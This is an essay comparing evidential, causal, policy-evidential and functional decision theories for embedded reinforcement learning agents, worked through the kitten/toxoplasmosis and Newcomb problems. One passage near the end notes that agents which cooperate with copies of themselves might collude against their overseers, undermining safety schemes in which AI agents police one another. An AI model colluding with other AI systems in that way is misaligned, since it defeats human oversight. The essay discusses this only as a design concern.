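Wyeth and Hutter (2025) make the same criticism of their own agent, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent that stands outside its environment. Joint AIXI uses a single model to predict both its percepts and its actions, and they describe it as a kind of SAEDT. In a footnote, they call its decision rule "somewhat short-sighted" because the agent plans ahead without conditioning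 on the decisions it intends to make.

However, conditioning on those decisions can break a requirement that models of an environment normally satisfy. Roughly, no later action may raise the probability of an earlier percept. Wyeth and Hutter report that an older formula of Hutter's, which can be seen as an attempt at such conditioning, breaks this requirement. SPEDT's predictions break it too. The probability that the agent falls ill at step 1 is 10/31 if it plans to refrain at step 2, and 10/19 if it plans to pet.

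That alone need not trouble an evidentialist. If petting is evidence of infection, then being the kind of agent that pets may be too, and infection makes illness at step 1 more likely. The more serious question is whether SPEDT's formula measures what kind of agent is choosing.

### The action that does nothing

The empty action after illness should be irrelevant to whether the agent sees the doctor, because it yields no reward and changes nothing. But its probability is a factor in the first row of the table of histories, so it affects how likely illness seems.

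Everitt and colleagues do not vary this probability, but their formula shows what would happen. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the planned empty action. The three histories then have probabilities of 0.2p, 0.01 and 0.2, and the value of skipping the doctor and refraining is:

(−2p − 0.1) / (0.2p + 0.21)

With p = 0.5 this is −110/31, as before. It falls below −4 once p exceeds 37/60, or about 0.62, and the SPEDT agent then sees the doctor:

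| Probability p of the planned empty action | Probability of illness | Value of skipping and refraining | SPEDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.30 | Skip the doctor |
| 0.5 (as in the code) | 0.35 | −3.55 | Skip the doctor |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | −4.87 | See the doctor |
| 1 (illness ends the episode) | 0.51 | −5.12 | See the doctor |

The values under SAEDT and SCDT stay the same throughout, because neither theory uses a later action to predict an earlier percept.

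The last row is arguably the most natural model. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the problem, falling ill at once is an end point with no action after it. If the calculation followed the diagram, skipping the doctor and refraining would be worth −210/41, and the choice about the doctor would be the same under SPEDT as under the other two theories. The paper would then have no example in which SAEDT and SPEDT lead to different choices.

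In that model, planning to refrain even raises the probability of infection slightly, from 0.5 to 21/41. Among healthy agents that skip the doctor, 80% have histories that fit the plan, because the other 20% pet the kitten. The figure is 84% among infected agents, most of whom fall ill before they meet a kitten and so cannot break the plan.

This is because SPEDT conditions on the agent's actual history fitting its policy, which is different from the agent having the policy. A student who learns that she answered every question on a test correctly has some reason to think the test was short, because a short test offers fewer chances to make a mistake. Similarly, a history is more likely to fit a plan if it contains few actions, or only actions to which the model assigns high probability. Learning that its history will fit the plan would therefore give the agent evidence about which history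 it will be. But the agent has not learned this; it has only adopted a plan that it would follow whether it was sick or healthy.

### Can the agent plan bad news away?

Everitt and colleagues used time consistency to answer the worry that an SPEDT agent could make rain less likely by planning to do improbable things if it rained. This works when the agent has reason to prefer another action, even slightly, because it would then drop the improbable one once the rain had started. In the doctor problem, however, the two empty actions after illness are equally good, so the agent has no reason to abandon a plan to take either of them.

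Suppose the model gives one empty action a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the agent plans to take the likely one, skipping the doctor is worth −4.87, so the agent sees the doctor. If it plans to take the unlikely one, skipping the doctor is worth −1.30, so it stays at home. Both policies count as optimal and time-consistent under the definition. If the agent chooses between them by their value, it picks the second. It then considers illness fairly unlikely because it plans to respond to illness with a pointless action that it rarely takes.

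With two empty actions, a plan of this kind always exists, because at least one of the actions has a probability of 0.5 or less. An SPEDT agent that breaks ties in its own favour therefore always skips the doctor in this model. It sees the doctor only if something else fixes its choice on a likely action, or if illness ends the episode and leaves no action to choose.

The problem can arise without an exact tie. Suppose that resting in bed is slightly better for a sick agent than getting up, but the agent's model gives resting a probability of only 0.1. Planning to rest is then time consistent, and it makes illness look unlikely, even though the agent did not choose resting for its improbability. If the model instead gave resting a probability of 0.9, the agent would see the doctor. Time consistency prevents an SPEDT agent from choosing a worse action later to get better news now, but the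 probability of a later action can still distort the news.

### What kind of agent am I?

A theory that updated directly on the kind of agent one is would condition on the agent's disposition. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) provides a way to represent this. In its graphs, each variable has a parent that determines how the variable responds to its other causes. For a decision, this parent is the decision rule, which specifies what the agent would do after each possible observation. One can then condition on the rule, whether or not those observations ever occur.

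MacDermott and colleagues treat only problems with a single decision, but the idea is easy to apply here. Suppose that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones are disposed to leave kittens alone. An agent with that disposition is infected with probability 0.2, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. It skips the doctor, as SPEDT recommends in the original model, and would do so at any fee above 2. The empty action doesn't affect this result, provided that infected and healthy agents are equally inclined to each version of it.

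So there is a sound argument for SPEDT's verdict, but SPEDT's formula does not express it. The two calculations differ because 80% of infected agents never meet a kitten. Conditioning on the disposition takes into account what these agents would have done with a kitten, while conditioning on the history takes into account only that they fall ill and perform an empty action.

The argument also needs an assumption that the environment model doesn't include. The model gives a probability of 0.8 that an infected agent pets a kitten it has met, which could mean two things. The parasite may give four out of five of its hosts a settled disposition to pet kittens, as in the calculation above, or it may affect all its hosts alike, so that each pets any kitten it meets with probability 0.8. In the second case, no infected agent is more disposed to refrain than any other, and the 0.8 and 0.2 describe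 only what happens when an agent meets a kitten. A plan made beforehand would then arguably be no evidence about infection. Skipping the doctor and refraining would be worth −5, and the agent should pay the fee.

Meulemans and colleagues set policy-evidential theory aside in their framework for embedded agents, partly because they found it "hard to formalize" there. The doctor problem shows one source of the difficulty. Probabilities of actions do not determine probabilities of dispositions. Each agent in this problem meets at most one kitten. If the same hosts met several, observers could tell the two kinds of parasite apart, because committed petters would pet every kitten and hosts of the other kind would sometimes refrain.

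## What do the verdicts imply for the design of reinforcement learning agents?

Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer for embedded agents. They think an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and also pet the kitten, and each theory gets only one of these right. The conclusion is reasonable, but their model can't support it alone. With suitable payoffs, the model represents the two problems identically, so an agent whose decision rule uses only the model can't both take one box and pet the kitten. The agent also needs to know whether the hidden state depends on how it makes decisions, which it may never learn if it never pets a kitten.

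### What counts as winning

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by "whether you win", meaning whether you get the most utility, even if the decisions seem crazy. They count one-boxing and petting as winning.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with a contract, the agent can first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. Signing also changes the prediction to one-boxing. The evidential agents don't sign, because they will take one box anyway and expect $990,000. The SCDT agent signs and then takes one box, which leaves it with $700,000, or $290,000 less than the evidential agents expect.

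The SCDT agent signs because it expects only $501,000 from two-boxing without the contract. Even that estimate is far too high, since two-boxers average $11,000. In the agent's model, the box is full with probability one half. That would be correct for an agent equally likely to take one box or two, but this agent is certain to take two.

### Two problems with the same model

Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem holds either 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 1, and the predictor is right 80% of the time. Let an empty box correspond to infection and two-boxing to petting. Each hidden state has probability 0.5. The agent two-boxes with probability 0.8 if the box is empty and 0.2 if it is full, which are the petting rates of infected and healthy agents. The payoffs also match:

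| Hidden state | Action | Newcomb's problem | Kitten problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, or infected | Two-box, or pet | 1 | −9 |
| Empty, or infected | One-box, or refrain | 0 | −10 |
| Full, or healthy | Two-box, or pet | 11 | 1 |
| Full, or healthy | One-box, or refrain | 10 | 0 |

Each payoff in Newcomb's problem is 10 higher than its counterpart in the toxoplasmosis problem, and this difference does not affect which action is better. Everitt and colleagues also use the same causal graph for both problems. A rule that uses only the probabilities, the utilities and this graph must therefore recommend either one-boxing and not petting, as EDT does, or two-boxing and petting, as CDT does.

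Comparing average payoffs doesn't help either. One-boxers average 8 and two-boxers 3, while refrainers average −2 and petters −7. If the first gap shows that one-boxing is better, the second seems to show that refraining is better. An agent's decision theory affects what is in the box but not whether the agent is infected, which distinguishes the two cases, but the model doesn't include this fact.

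In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) report that Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In both problems, something the act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the large prize, and the agent then decides whether to take a small, certain one. Defenders of CDT conclude that one-boxing is as irrational as giving up smoking to avoid bad news.

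The shared graph is arguably wrong for Newcomb's problem. It has an arrow from the contents of the box to the choice, but secretly emptying the box would not make anyone two-box. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about the prediction, and attribute its correlation with the choice to a common cause, the agent's predisposition. A graph with this common cause is better, and it distinguishes the two problems. But EDT and CDT still give the same verdicts as before, because neither uses the difference.

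### Commitments and decision rules

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem with the same test that Yudkowsky applied to the toxoplasmosis problem. A CDT agent would commit to one-boxing before the prediction is made but would not commit to giving up smoking, because its commitment can affect the prediction but not whether it has the lesion.

With the payoffs above, a CDT agent that the predictor expects to two-box gets 3 on average. Binding itself to one-box raises this to 8, so the commitment is worth up to 5. Binding itself to leave the kitten alone lowers its expected utility from −4 to −5, so it would need at least 1 in compensation to agree.

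A two-boxer can accept all this and still two-box, using the familiar argument that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can do this. For example, a predictor could reward only agents that choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory as a result. They reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent decides, not how it decides, and that any agent can predictably take one box. This answers the charge of unfairness fairly well, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the effects of the present act matter.

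Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), gives agents the benefit of the commitment even if they never made it. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but if both work properly, the answers must agree. The predictor contains a model of the agent's decision function, so a different output would mean a different prediction. Because a parasite contains no such model, the FDT agent treats its chance of infection as the same whether or not it pets the kitten.

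The mechanised causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues include the agent's decision rule as a variable. EDT conditions on the decision and CDT intervenes on it, whereas FDT intervenes on the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction. In the kitten problem, the parasite may influence the decision or even the rule, but no arrow runs from the rule to the parasite, so setting the rule leaves the probability of infection at 0.5.

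| Calculation | One-box | Two-box | Refrain | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the decision (EDT) | 8 | 3 | −2 | −7 |
| Intervene on the decision (CDT) | 5 | 6 | −5 | −4 |
| Intervene on the decision rule (FDT) | 8 | 3 | −5 | −4 |

Only an FDT agent both one-boxes and pets. If one extends FDT to a sequence of choices by setting the whole policy at once, the agent also pets when the illness arrives a step later, unlike an SCDT agent. It even one-boxes after looking into the opaque box, because this version of FDT does not condition on what the agent has seen. Everitt and colleagues consider one-boxing the winning choice when the agent can look, but none of their three theories recommends it.

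The difficulty is in drawing the graph, because an intervention on an agent's decision rule could mean two things. If the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the intervention could alter only the agent's own running program, leaving the copy unchanged, or it could alter what their shared source code computes, changing both. FDT requires the second meaning, but Meulemans and colleagues object that nobody has yet defined mathematically what would happen if a fixed algorithm produced a different output. The distinction hardly matters in the kitten problem, where neither kind of intervention affects the parasite, but it matters a great deal for an agent operating among programs similar to its own.

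Designers also do not always want the agent to win. MacDermott and colleagues note that some safety proposals have AI agents police one another, hoping that each will find it best to defect from any conspiracy. Agents that cooperate with their copies might instead collude against their overseers.

### Where does the agent's model of itself come from?

Everitt and colleagues give the agent an accurate model because they study planning rather than learning. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn its model. In their setup, however, the hidden state is fixed for the agent's whole life, so the agent observes only one case, infected or healthy, and could not learn from it that infected agents pet more often. It would need records of other agents, or many episodes with a new chance of infection in each. But an agent that learns from the records of others may misread its own choices,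 as the agent in Ortega and colleagues' prize example does.

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI learns its model from experience. The model averages over a large class of hypotheses about the sequence of actions and percepts, giving more weight to those that have predicted it well. Because the hypotheses cover actions as well as percepts, an action can change what the agent expects from its environment, as under SAEDT.

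Wyeth and Hutter prove that this model can fail in a simple environment where the reward always equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of actions, the probability that the model assigns to the rewards so far shrinks towards zero, although a person would see the pattern at once. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence stops. If the model's predictions are rescaled to add up to one, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make the original model fail, which they chose for the proof to cause as much trouble as possible.

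Meulemans and colleagues give their SAEDT agent hypotheses called "universes", each of which combines a policy for the agent with an environment. They prove that if the agent's initial beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that stands outside its environment. The kitten problem shows why:

| Universe | Linked beliefs | Independent beliefs |
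|---|---|---|
| Infected, pets 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Infected, pets 20% of the time | 0 | 0.25 |
| Healthy, pets 80% of the time | 0 | 0.25 |
| Healthy, pets 20% of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In both columns the agent starts with a 0.5 chance of being infected and a 0.5 chance of petting. With linked beliefs, petting raises the probability of infection to 0.8, so the agent refrains. With independent beliefs, the agent learns from petting only that it probably likes petting, so the probability of infection stays at 0.5 and the agent pets.

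A designer could therefore get the agent to pet the kitten by making its beliefs about itself independent of its beliefs about its surroundings, but the agent would then lose the evidence that leads it to cooperate with its copies. Meulemans and colleagues want to keep that evidence. They argue that an embedded agent's choice is part of the world's natural course, not an outside intervention, so an agent that ignores the evidence from its choices will predict badly. They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always links the two kinds of belief. A universe in which the agent and its surroundings share code has a shorter description, so it gets a higher prior probability.

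This is a good argument for cooperating with a copy. But it applies equally to the parasite, which is linked to the agent's behaviour without resembling the agent. The agent conditions on its action in both cases, so it would cooperate with its copy and leave the kitten alone.

### The agent that never pets

An agent's model of itself may be wrong at first and improve with experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the self-model converges to the agent's actual policy if the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent assigns positive weight to the universe that combines this policy with the true environment. This condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the beliefs. Adding a hypothesis can change the agent's behaviour, and the new behaviour may still be missing from its hypotheses. The researchers construct a class of hypotheses that avoids this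 problem, but their ideal agents are incomputable, and they expect practical approximations to violate the condition.

Suppose that the condition holds and that an evidential agent meets a kitten every day, with a new 0.5 chance of infection each time. It begins with the usual figures and refrains. It learns that it always refrains and that it falls ill on half of those days, rather than the fifth it had expected. It therefore lowers its value for refraining from −2 to −5. But it never pets a kitten, so it never observes how often illness follows petting. If it still expects an 80% chance of illness after petting, it values petting at −7 and keeps refraining. It would also keep refraining with any other estimate above 60%.

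The convergence result does not rule this out, because it covers only histories that can occur. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, however poor, an agent can hold beliefs that make the policy look optimal and that its experience never contradicts. They add that linked beliefs can make such traps worse. An ordinary agent may wrongly believe that an action causes harm, but an embedded agent may also believe that merely taking the action would reveal that it lives in a bad world. The kitten problem is a mild example of this.

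The value of what it would learn may be enough to make the agent try petting. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that its own petting is no evidence of infection. It then values petting at 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1 × (−4) = −6.7, so one experiment appears to be 1.7 worse than not petting. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gains 1 from every later kitten. Even if a single experiment showed for certain whether the hypothesis is true, the agent would need to expect more than 17 further kittens to think it worthwhile. An agent with too short a life or too low a prior on the hypothesis would never try.

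A designer could instead make the agent explore by having it pet on occasional days chosen by a random number generator. The parasite does not affect the generator, so half of these days end in illness and petting yields −4 on average. An agent that learns from these averages will start to pet.

The same method goes wrong in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows the agent's usual policy but can't foresee its random choices. While the agent normally takes one box, the opaque box is full 80% of the time. One-boxing then averages 8, but two-boxing at random averages 9, so the agent switches. Once it normally takes two boxes, the predictor fills the opaque box only 20% of the time. Two-boxing now averages 3 and one-boxing at random averages 2, so the agent never switches back. Exploring single actions therefore leads the agent to CDT's choice in both problems.

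To one-box and pet, the agent would have to experiment with whole policies. It could choose policies at random, follow each for a long stretch and compare their average payoffs. This works only if the problem recurs many times and the predictor examines the agent again after each change of policy. Under those conditions, always one-boxing averages 8 and always two-boxing 3, while always petting averages −4 and always refraining −5. These are the values that FDT assigns, and the agent can find them without a theory of what its algorithm might have computed. An agent that faces the problem once must get the same information from its designer.
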